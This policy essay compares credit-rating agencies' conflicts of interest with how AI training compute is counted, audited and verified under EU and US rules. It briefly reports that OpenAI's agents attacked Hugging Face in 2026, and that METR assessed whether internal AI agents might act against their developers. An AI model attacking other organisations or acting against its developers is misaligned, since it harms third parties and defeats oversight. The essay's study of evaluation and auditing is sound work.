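Investors' habits also protect the largest agencies. Many investment mandates and bond indices specify which agencies' ratings count, so a bond without one of those ratings may be harder to sell. Compliance costs also weigh more heavily on small agencies. When the SEC adopted its 2014 rules, it acknowledged that they might discourage new entrants, and it adjusted some of them to reduce the burden.

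### Why issuers still pay

Neither the United States nor the EU ended the issuer-pays model. SEC staff still call it the agencies' primary business model. The EU's rules on rotation, second ratings and small agencies are all written on the assumption that issuers hire the agencies. In Britain, which kept a version of the EU regulation after leaving the EU, the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* lists the three largest agencies as issuer-paid.

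The original reasons for having issuers pay, free-riding by investors and access to private information, still apply. Issuer payment also keeps most ratings free to the public, so switching to subscriptions could leave small investors with less information.

Defenders also point out that other payers have their own interests, as insurers do when they commission private ratings. The SEC staff note that a subscriber planning to buy new bonds may prefer low ratings, because the bonds would then pay a higher yield. The staff think the pressure to shop for ratings is worse in private ratings than in public ones, because outsiders can't scrutinise private ratings.

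The Structured Finance Association, whose members include issuers, investors and rating agencies, discussed at length other ways of choosing and paying agencies. SFA (2020) summarises speakers' accounts of obstacles to other payment models in both the corporate and structured bond markets. In a later briefing, the association emphasised strong rules to manage the conflicts within issuer-pays and asked the SEC to consider how much its oversight had already changed (SFA, 2021).

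These are good reasons not to force investors to pay, but much weaker reasons to let issuers choose the agency, which is the practice the Franken amendment would have changed. Under the amendment, issuers would still have paid, ratings would have stayed free to the public, and the assigned agency could have had the same access to private records. The remaining objections were about cost, the appearance of government approval and whether a board could judge agencies well. Those are serious practical questions, and a trial on some types of structured security could have answered a few of them. Section 939F is still law, and the SEC could still run such a trial.

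## How much judgment goes into a training-compute figure

A compute auditor should have much less room for opinion than a rating agency had. A credit rating is a forecast, so an agency can defend a generous one for years before events prove it wrong, whereas a training-compute figure mostly describes work that computers have already done and that left records. But when a model's total is close to a compute threshold, the auditor's judgment can still determine which side it falls on. The arithmetic is fairly simple, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what to count.

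### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission (2025) describes two standard methods in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI models. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is how long they run, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the run achieves.

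Suppose 30,000 chips run for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Each has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the Commission's figure for NVIDIA's H100 chip. At full speed, the chips would do 2.56 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation they would do 1.03 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and Illinois, but at 38% they would do 9.7 × 10^25, below the threshold.

The number of chips, the running time and the peak speed are usually easy to establish. Utilisation is harder because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, and some break down. In two of its worked examples, the Commission took the chip-hours from a model's published description and assumed 50% utilisation. On that assumption, the total here would be 1.28 × 10^26.

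The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

- P is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training. If it goes through the same text twice, those tokens count twice.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, uses two of them, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, uses about four. With 500 billion parameters and 34 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP.

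Many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and for these models P should include only the active parameters. If the model had 2 trillion parameters, of which 500 billion were active, using all 2 trillion would make the total four times too high.

An auditor can check the two methods against each other. A total of 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP implies that the chips achieved 39.8% utilisation. If the developer reports 38%, the hardware method gives enough compute for only about 32.5 trillion tokens, so the auditor could ask how the developer trained the model on 34 trillion. There might be an innocent explanation, such as the developer having measured utilisation only in the first few weeks of the run.

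But this check is weaker than it looks if the developer calculated its utilisation from the number of tokens. Engineers often do this by multiplying 6 × P by the tokens processed per second and dividing by the chips' peak speed. Putting that figure into the hardware formula gives the second method's answer again. For an independent check, the auditor needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as the chips' performance counters.

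The second formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with others in the same input, which grows with the length of the input. According to the 2020 scaling-law paper that the Commission cites for the formula, this adds a fraction of roughly

input length / (12 × width)

where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. For a model with a width of 16,384, inputs of 8,192 tokens add about 4%. Inputs of 131,072 tokens add about 67%, although developers typically use inputs that long for only a small part of training. Even 4% can matter to a model that is 2% below a threshold.

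### What belongs in the total

As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. A developer that follows this rule in good faith still has to make decisions about several kinds of work:

- Engineers sometimes find that a run has gone wrong, return to an earlier saved version of the model and throw away several days of training.
- After the main run, known as pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on selected examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.
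- Some of the training text is synthetic, meaning that an AI model wrote it.
- To save memory, a training program may discard intermediate results from the forward pass and compute them again for the backward pass.
- Chips can work with shorter, less precise numbers, which lets them do more operations per second.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Stephen Casper and colleagues recommend a broader count than the Commission's. They would include everything the developer spent on the project before the final system, with exceptions for freely available resources and for work that only reduces risks to society.

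Adding some plausible extras to the model with 500 billion parameters shows how much this matters. In this hypothetical case, later training used 14% as much compute as the main run, and engineers discarded five days of work out of an additional 5% of running time. The model also wrote 5 trillion tokens of unpublished synthetic text, at two operations per parameter for each token. The program recomputed the whole forward pass, which raises the operations per parameter from six to eight.

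| Work | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 10.2 | Count | Count |
| Later training | 1.4 | Count | Count, except training that only reduces risks |
| Synthetic data | 0.5 | Count | Count |
| Discarded days | 0.5 | Unclear | Count |
| Recomputation | 3.4 | Leave out | Count |
| Total | | 12.1 or 12.6 | Up to 16.0 |

The broadest total is 57% higher than the main run alone, even though nobody has misstated the number of chips or tokens. If every item were a fifth smaller, the Commission's rules would give 9.7 × 10^25 without the discarded days and 1.01 × 10^26 with them. If a state used those rules with its own threshold, whether its law applied would then depend on one unclear item, the discarded days.

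It is unclear whether compute from the discarded days counts, because they resemble two things that the Commission treats differently. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. But it doesn't have to count failed experiments whose only benefit was what its researchers learned. The discarded training updated the model's parameters, but none of those updates remain in the finished model.

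State law leaves even more to the auditor's judgment. California's definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It doesn't mention synthetic data or recomputation, so an auditor would have to decide whether to count them.

### Later training, teacher models and recomputation

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They reported that fine-tuning usually used around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. They added that developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times, so counting fine-tuning would require repeated measurements. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so leaving out reinforcement learning would now be harder to justify.

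Reinforcement learning is also harder to measure. The model first generates attempts, at about two operations per parameter for each token, and then trains on some of them at about six. If an auditor applies the formula only to the attempts used for training, the total will be too low. Chips also tend to have much lower utilisation when generating text than during pre-training, so using one average utilisation figure for the whole project can make the estimate badly wrong. It's safer to estimate each stage separately and add up the results.

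Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, can make a much bigger difference. If the teacher took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the new model took 5 × 10^25, the new model's total is either well below the states' threshold or more than three times the threshold, depending on whether the teacher's training compute counts. Casper and colleagues think it should count. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. They say it learned partly from another DeepSeek model, and that the $6 million excludes the cost of training that other model.

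Casper and colleagues cite the Commission's draft guidelines as supporting the inclusion of compute used to train teacher models, but the final version lets developers leave it out. The exclusion is defensible because a developer may not know how much compute went into another company's model, and one large teacher could push dozens of small models over a threshold. But the official total can then miss most of the compute behind a model's abilities. Under the final guidelines, a developer that builds directly on another model's parameters must still include the compute used to train them.

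I think the example shows that the Commission has the better argument on recomputation. Two developers could train identical models and get totals a third apart just because one had less memory.

 Counting everything the hardware did would be simpler to audit, though, because a chip's counters don't separate repeated operations from new ones.

Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever the precision of its number format. Mistakes are still easy because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If an engineer measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak and someone else multiplies it by the 16-bit peak, the total will be about half what it should be.

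### How much error the EU allows

Developers may use any method as long as, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission allows the 30% margin partly because developers may have to make the estimate before training ends, when running time and utilisation are still forecasts.

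The margin is wide compared with the differences that matter near a threshold. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be within the margin even if the true total were 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The reported figure must still be the developer's best estimate, so it can't simply pick the lowest number in the range. But an auditor who got 1.1 × 10^25 would struggle to prove that a report of 9 × 10^24 was dishonest. Once training is over, a much narrower margin would be reasonable for the main run.

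The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* confirms that they will guide enforcement. The Commission can revise them as technology changes. Much of the later debate has been about the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, despite requests from experts and EU governments.

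### Records that could settle a dispute

Different records cover different inputs to the formulas. Job logs show which chips a run used and when. Training logs show how many tokens the model processed, and an auditor can count the parameters in the saved model. If the logs are genuine and complete, these records should settle most factual disputes about the main run.

Cloud bills are useful because another company produced them for its own commercial reasons. The example run used 72 million chip-hours. At full 16-bit speed, H100s would need about 28 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a developer whose bills total less than that can't have reached the threshold using H100s and 16-bit arithmetic. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer's total use is an upper limit on any single job, even if the cloud company doesn't know what the customer was doing.

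That limit won't settle a close case, because bills for 72 million chip-hours are consistent with any total up to 2.56 × 10^26, including the totals implied by both 38% and 40% utilisation. Ansari rates billing records as ready for use now, but notes that each provider has only its own records and that they don't cover a developer's own data centres. For those data centres, an auditor would need an inventory of the chips and an account of how the developer used them.

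*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how such an account could work. A data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, and a verifier checks the entries. If the register accounts for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few are left for a large undeclared run. Scher and Thiergart designed this for agreements between countries, but think many of the methods could also apply to companies.

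An auditor could check a declared training job by rerunning part of it, much as a back-check repeats a measurement of a factory chimney's emissions. Repeating one hour of a 100-day run would take only about 0.04% of the compute. The auditor could start from a saved version of the model, train it on the recorded data and measure how many tokens the chips process in that hour. If the cluster hasn't changed much, this directly measures utilisation, which is otherwise the least certain number in the hardware formula. The auditor would still need the logs to know whether that hour was typical.

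Power use is a cruder check. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the example would draw about 42 megawatts for 100 days. A meter could confirm a draw of about that size on the stated dates, but it couldn't distinguish 38% from 40% utilisation. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring misclassifies other heavy computing as AI training.

An auditor cannot determine from any of these records whether discarded training should count. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to file an itemised report. For each activity, the developer would explain its purpose, show the calculation, and justify any estimate or exemption. An auditor could then match each line to the logs, and a regulator could dispute one item without redoing the whole count. Casper and colleagues accept that such reports would be a burden and could expose sensitive information.

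They also suggest a separate threshold for development cost, since the amount spent may be clear when the number of operations isn't. Cost would be a useful cross-check on the compute used when a developer buys queries from other AI companies, which often don't disclose how much compute a query takes.

Regulators can already demand some of this information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. But Ansari's 2026 review found no regime with an independent technical check, which a right to request records does not provide.

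### Counting operations on the chip

The most direct solution would be a tamper-resistant counter on each chip. The H100 already has counters that track operations, but its designers meant them for finding faults and improving performance, and Ansari considers them too weak to rely on if a developer has a reason to alter the result. He says secure on-chip metering still needs research and development. One estimate he cites is that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it.

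In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a separate processor that would monitor an AI chip from inside a protected enclosure. They describe how it could count the operations in a run spread over many chips without revealing the model's details. They hoped for large-scale use by 2027, perhaps by adding devices to existing chips. If manufacturers instead build the system into new chips, Petrie and Aarne expect those chips to displace older hardware in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after work starts. Auditors will probably have to depend on ordinary records until close to 2030, perhaps longer.

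Accounting rules would still be necessary even with a perfect counter of operations. The count would include recomputed results, safety tests and failed experiments, and someone would have to decide which of those operations count toward the model's training compute.

### How far leading models are from the thresholds

These choices don't matter much for the largest models. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 50 times the EU's threshold and five times the states' threshold of 10^26. An auditor would have to leave out four-fifths of the compute to bring the figure down to the states' threshold.

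Most leading developers don't publish their totals, so newer models may well have used more, and outsiders have to estimate compute from whatever is public. To look for models above 10^25 FLOP from less well-known developers, Epoch AI checked whether the models' test scores matched those of models already known to be above that threshold. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but it can't establish whether a model is 5% over the threshold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five top developers use for research, training and running their models. These estimates could reveal a wildly implausible reported total, but not a small undercount.

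A more capable model wasn't necessarily trained with more compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 wasn't clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that large AI companies use a lot of compute on experiments to improve their methods. Most of that compute would be outside the Commission's count. Some very capable models could therefore be much closer to 10^26 than Grok 4 is.

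Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that the exact method of counting wasn't critical because training compute was growing so fast. Epoch AI puts the growth at about five times a year. At that rate, growth in the size of a developer's largest models would make up for a 30% undercount in about two months. This is a good reason not to worry about undercounting the largest models, but each model has its own total, and developers also release smaller models that may stay near a threshold.

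The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. The models close to that threshold will mostly come from developers well behind the leaders. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, as a study cited by Ansari recommends, those models would be clearly below it, and the accounting choices would matter most for the same models as in the American states.

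## Who chooses and pays AI auditors under current laws and contracts

American lawmakers began writing outside audits of safety practices into AI law in 2026. None of the main laws and bills requires an auditor to recount a model's training compute, even though several use that total to decide which developers they cover. Developers choose their own auditors under all the American schemes, and only the EU lets a regulator send in experts it chooses.

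| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who gets the report | Does anyone check the compute figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer, by implication | Developer, which passes on a redacted copy | Not required |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whoever wants an audit | The audited company may pay | The audited company | Not required |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill), yearly audit | Developer | Developer | Developer, which passes on a redacted copy | Not required |
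| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment by an IVO | Developer, from a licensed list | Left to regulations | Commerce Department and developer together | Not required |
| White House accord | Developer | Left open | A board committee oversees findings | Not required |
| EU AI Act | AI Office | European Commission | AI Office | Only if the AI Office decides to |

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, after the state House passed it by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary from the law firm Skadden, describes it as the first state law to make leading AI developers hire independent auditors.

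The audit duty applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer must retain a third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

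The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards, but no such standards exist yet for compute.

### California

Accounts of California's SB 813 conflict because the bill changed a great deal before it passed. A committee of the California State Assembly analysed an earlier draft that included a standards commission, and some summaries still describe the commission as part of the law. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* confirms that the scheme is voluntary.

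SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for recognising IVOs, the private bodies that would assess AI systems. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but no part of the payment may depend on the results. Each IVO must send the state a yearly report on its methods and on any change in its funding relevant to its independence. The law doesn't require IVOs to send the state their findings about individual companies.

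Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may conduct a "covered AI audit". Both laws define this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from having financial or business ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie by itself.

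AB 1405 also restricts job moves between auditors and their clients. An auditor can't assign someone to an audit if they held a relevant job at the client within the past 12 months, and nobody may negotiate for a job with the client while working on its audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining a client for a year after the audit, but the final version lets them accept a job there as soon as they finish.

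A developer near the threshold in California's frontier AI law needs a process for counting compute, if only to know whether the law applies. An audit of that process might therefore be a covered AI audit. But nobody has to commission one, and the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone but the client, so a company that disliked the auditor's count could keep the report private.

Under SB 813, having an audit done brings a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

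Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both measures, while a software trade association opposed them, saying they added to a patchwork of rules. Virginia's legislature has so far only ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

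### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American rules on AI auditors are in a bill that Congress hasn't passed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its text of July 2026 has three tiers of developer, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each such model it releases and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
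- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. It must hire an outside auditor every year.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. It must also retain a licensed IVO.

The yearly auditor checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. Section 4 bars the developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the work, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the results. This rules out the arrangement under which rating agencies typically earned their fee only if they issued the rating, but an auditor may still hope that the same client will hire it again next year.

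The auditor gives its report to the developer, which publishes a redacted version within 30 days and sends it to the Commerce Department and the attorney general. The developer must also give the department an unredacted copy of anything it redacts, so it can withhold findings from the public but not from the department.

Section 5 gives IVOs a broader task, which is to judge both whether a very large developer follows its safety measures and whether those measures are good enough. An IVO must report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so a developer that wanted to soften a finding would have to do so before the IVO finished the report.

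Section 5 has no payment rule of its own. The bill leaves conflicts of interest to regulations, which the department would have to write within 180 days of enactment. The regulations must make IVOs report where their money comes from, and an applicant would get a licence only if it showed that it was independent of the AI industry. I doubt that any simple test will settle whether an IVO is independent, because only very large AI developers would have to hire one. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether IVOs were independent in practice.

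The bill would give IVOs some reason to be strict. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turned out not to meet the required level of risk mitigation, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was to blame for not making it. Moody's and S&P faced no such rule before 2008. But an IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

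The department could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This is the closest thing in any of the American texts to the Gujarat back-checks. However, the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do the second assessment or set how often the department should order one.

None of these checks covers training compute. Under the bill, a developer's public report on a new model must include details such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses, but not the compute total. The registration form for large developers doesn't include it either. The ban on knowingly false statements applies only to the public report, so it wouldn't cover a false compute figure that the developer had no duty to publish.

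The July text would also have stopped states from imposing their own audit duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's backers, lists the Illinois Act among the laws the bill targeted. Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, reports that the new version wouldn't override stronger state laws. Illinois's audits might therefore survive even if Congress passed the revised bill.

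### The White House accord and the EU's AI Office

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies. It calls on them to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do this, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and might gain from stricter qualifications, but the omission is serious. A developer could apparently keep its commitment by hiring the firm that helped design its controls, which AB 1405 will forbid for covered audits in California.

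The EU doesn't make developers hire an auditor to check their compute. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The notification depends on the developer's own count, but the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk if the developer failed to report it.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can demand documents from developers and began doing so in August 2026. If the documents don't show whether a developer has complied, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do this for it. The developer doesn't choose or pay these experts. An evaluation could presumably include the compute count, since the notification duty is one of the developer's obligations.

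A panel of independent scientists advises the AI Office. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU named 60 experts to the panel in June. Under Article 90, the panel can formally alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, which include the compute threshold. The panel would often have to rely on public information, and public estimates of compute are too rough to identify a model only slightly over the threshold.

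### Developers that report a figure below the threshold

Suppose a bank with $20 billion in annual revenue trains its own large model. Its engineers count 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but they leave out some discarded training that brings the true total under Illinois law to 1.03 × 10^26. The bank concludes that it isn't a frontier developer, so it publishes no safety framework, files no disclosure statement and hires no auditor. Even an honest, expert and independent auditor couldn't correct the mistake, because the bank wouldn't hire one.

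The Illinois attorney general could sue the bank for skipping the audit, but would first have to find out that the count was wrong. An employee is probably the most likely source. The Act amends the state's whistleblower law to protect people who report violations in good faith, which should cover an engineer who thought the bank had miscounted.

The gap is smaller for a developer that acknowledges having one frontier model, because it already has an auditor. If the developer claimed that a second model fell just below the threshold, the auditor could ask to see the compute count, since the developer might be failing to meet its duties for that model, but the Act doesn't clearly require the auditor to ask. Compute claims are therefore most likely to go unchecked at companies approaching the 10^26 threshold for the first time.

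The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the same gap, but the spending test makes it narrower. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years could easily afford that. If it says it has never trained a frontier model, it may be telling the truth, but it is an obvious company to check. Spending is also harder to hide than computing operations. Yet the bill doesn't require anyone to compare the two, and the Commerce Department can only raise the compute threshold, so it couldn't bring in developers clustering just below it.

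California's new laws don't require audits of any developer, regardless of size. The White House accord doesn't cover companies that haven't signed it.

The EU's law comes closest to covering the problem. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the compute used in training, even if it is below 10^25 floating-point operations, and must give it to the AI Office on request. Developers of free and open-source models below that threshold are exempt, but the AI Office can still ask them for information it needs to assess compliance. EU officials can therefore question a low figure without waiting for the developer to admit that the law applies, though it is unclear whether they will often do so for models near the threshold.

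### What outside evaluators do now

Outside evaluators already examine models at the leading AI companies, mostly under voluntary agreements. The most prominent evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior. From February to March 2026, it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents working inside those companies might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text.

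METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is a useful practice because readers of a redacted audit normally can't tell whether the missing passages would have changed the verdict.

METR also reviewed part of a risk report Anthropic wrote about itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that METR read a draft of an internal review, as well as five passages missing from the risk report's public version. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

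Evaluators have since gained closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

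These terms are better than the rating agencies' terms in one important respect. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can formally stop METR from publishing an unwelcome conclusion, whereas an issuer that disliked a proposed rating could often keep it from investors. But both companies chose their evaluators, and they could presumably decline to renew an agreement with one that caused too much trouble.

Developers also support auditors financially, though not always by paying a fee. In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. Stan reports that OpenAI gave METR free credits for its models, and that METR used about $400,000 of them in the investigation. The model METR used was from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

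METR couldn't pay salaries with those credits, but accepting them saved it from spending $400,000 of its own money to investigate another organization's incident. The company under investigation could still withhold such support next time. It's unclear whether the credits would violate the FRONTIER Act's ban on financial interests, because the July text doesn't define financial interests and allows developers to pay auditors outright.

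None of these evaluators certifies training compute. They study what models can do and how well companies control them, and access to a model doesn't reveal how many operations went into training it. A compute auditor would need job logs, token counts and cloud bills, most of which are easy to copy.

Rerunning part of the training would cost more. One hour on 30,000 chips would cost $60,000 at $2 per chip-hour, and the auditor would need the developer's own cluster, or a very similar one, to get a meaningful result. So even if a regulator paid the auditor's fee, the auditor might still depend on the developer for the most expensive part of the work.

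## Would payment by developers push certified compute figures down?

Payment by developers would probably push certified figures down for developers close to a threshold, though the error would usually be modest. This is an inference, because nobody has a set of compute certificates to compare with recounts, as economists compared S&P's ratings with its model. The only way to answer the question is to ask whether the conditions that inflated ratings would also hold for compute.

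Current law gives a company that counts itself below the threshold no reason to hire an auditor, so payment by developers would matter only if lawmakers changed that. A state could, for example, require every company that spends over $50 million on a training run to have its compute certified by an auditor the company hires. At $2 per chip-hour, $50 million buys 25 million H100 hours, too few to reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP even at full 16-bit speed. The rule would therefore cover nearly every company that might be over the threshold.

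### What compute auditors would share with rating agencies

Developers would choose their auditors much as issuers of mortgage bonds chose their rating agencies. Before hiring anyone, a developer could ask three audit firms whether they count discarded training, then pick the one that leaves it out. A rule that auditors must file every finished count with the regulator would stop the developer from hiding an unfavorable count, but it wouldn't cover these early conversations.

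The clients would also be few and large. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other fields usually treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. If all clients pay the same, a firm needs at least seven to stay under 15%. The paper says that auditors of leading AI companies probably could not stay under such a limit, and suggests that the limit may have to be higher or that firms could also take on other clients.

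A higher limit has a drawback. The certifier in the earlier model earns $10 million a year and would lose $40 million of future income if someone exposed it. If it has five equal clients, understating one client's figure protects $10 million, so the certifier comes out ahead on average unless the chance of exposure is above 25%.

Experts are scarce too. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of leading AI systems. Many experts also own shares in the companies, and the paper recommends barring lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit. Compute auditors would need people who have run large training clusters, most of whom presumably work for developers or cloud companies. An auditor might be reluctant to annoy a future employer, whoever paid for the audit.

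A certified total of 9.8 × 10^25 would free a company from legal duties even if everyone in the industry thought it was too low, just as an AAA rating cut a bank's capital requirement whether or not the bank believed the rating.

### Why a compute figure is harder to shade

Because a compute figure describes the past, a regulator that doubted it could have someone else redo the count from the same logs within weeks.

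A badly rated bond eventually defaults, but undercounting a model's compute doesn't change how well the model works, so someone would have to decide to check the count. If nobody orders a recount and the developer deletes its logs, the error may never be discovered.

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls compute accounting technically challenging. It expects auditors to take claims about compute on trust at its lower levels of assurance, and the two highest levels aren't feasible yet. But the accounting it describes includes finding large training runs that a company hasn't disclosed, so certifying one declared run should be easier.

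An auditor also has limited room to lower a count without falsifying anything. In the earlier hypothetical case, the broadest count was 57% above the main run alone. With those proportions, accounting choices can bring a model under 10^26 only if its broadest total is below about 1.57 × 10^26. Above that, someone would have to misstate the number of chips or tokens, which a cloud bill might reveal. Leaving out the compute behind a teacher model could lower the count by much more, so the counting rules need to be explicit about whether to include it.

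A bank had a reason to push for better ratings on almost every mortgage deal, but a developer benefits from a lower compute figure only when the figure is near a threshold.

Some developers may want a high figure. A start-up raising money could benefit from telling investors that it used a lot of compute, and a regulator could then ask why the certified figure was lower. This check won't always be available, because a low figure can also be good publicity, as when DeepSeek-V3 became famous partly for its small budget.

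Lenient counting rules may be the larger danger, just as S&P's CDO model mattered more than its concessions on single deals. If compute auditors all adopted a convention of not counting discarded training, each certificate would follow the rules, but many of the certified figures could be too low. A recount under the same convention would not reveal the undercount.

Payment by developers could push the figures down without anyone acting in bad faith. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation company, says that she always works with the client to define a good result, because clear standards don't exist. This may be unavoidable when the question is whether a navigation assistant distracts drivers. For compute, a regulator could write the definition, which would leave the auditor less to negotiate with the developer.

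### The dispute over developers choosing their verifiers

The published argument is mostly about independent verification organizations (IVOs) rather than compute auditors. Gabriel Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that letting developers select and pay these verifiers recreates the conflict of interest that discredited the rating agencies. A verifier that needs repeat business has a reason to grade gently, and a developer that shops around will find one that grades gently, so competition makes verifiers more lenient when it is supposed to improve them.

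Supporters reply that the government can revoke a lax verifier's licence. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this fails because the government would need enough expertise to second-guess the verifiers and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If it had both, he says, there would be much less reason to outsource verification.

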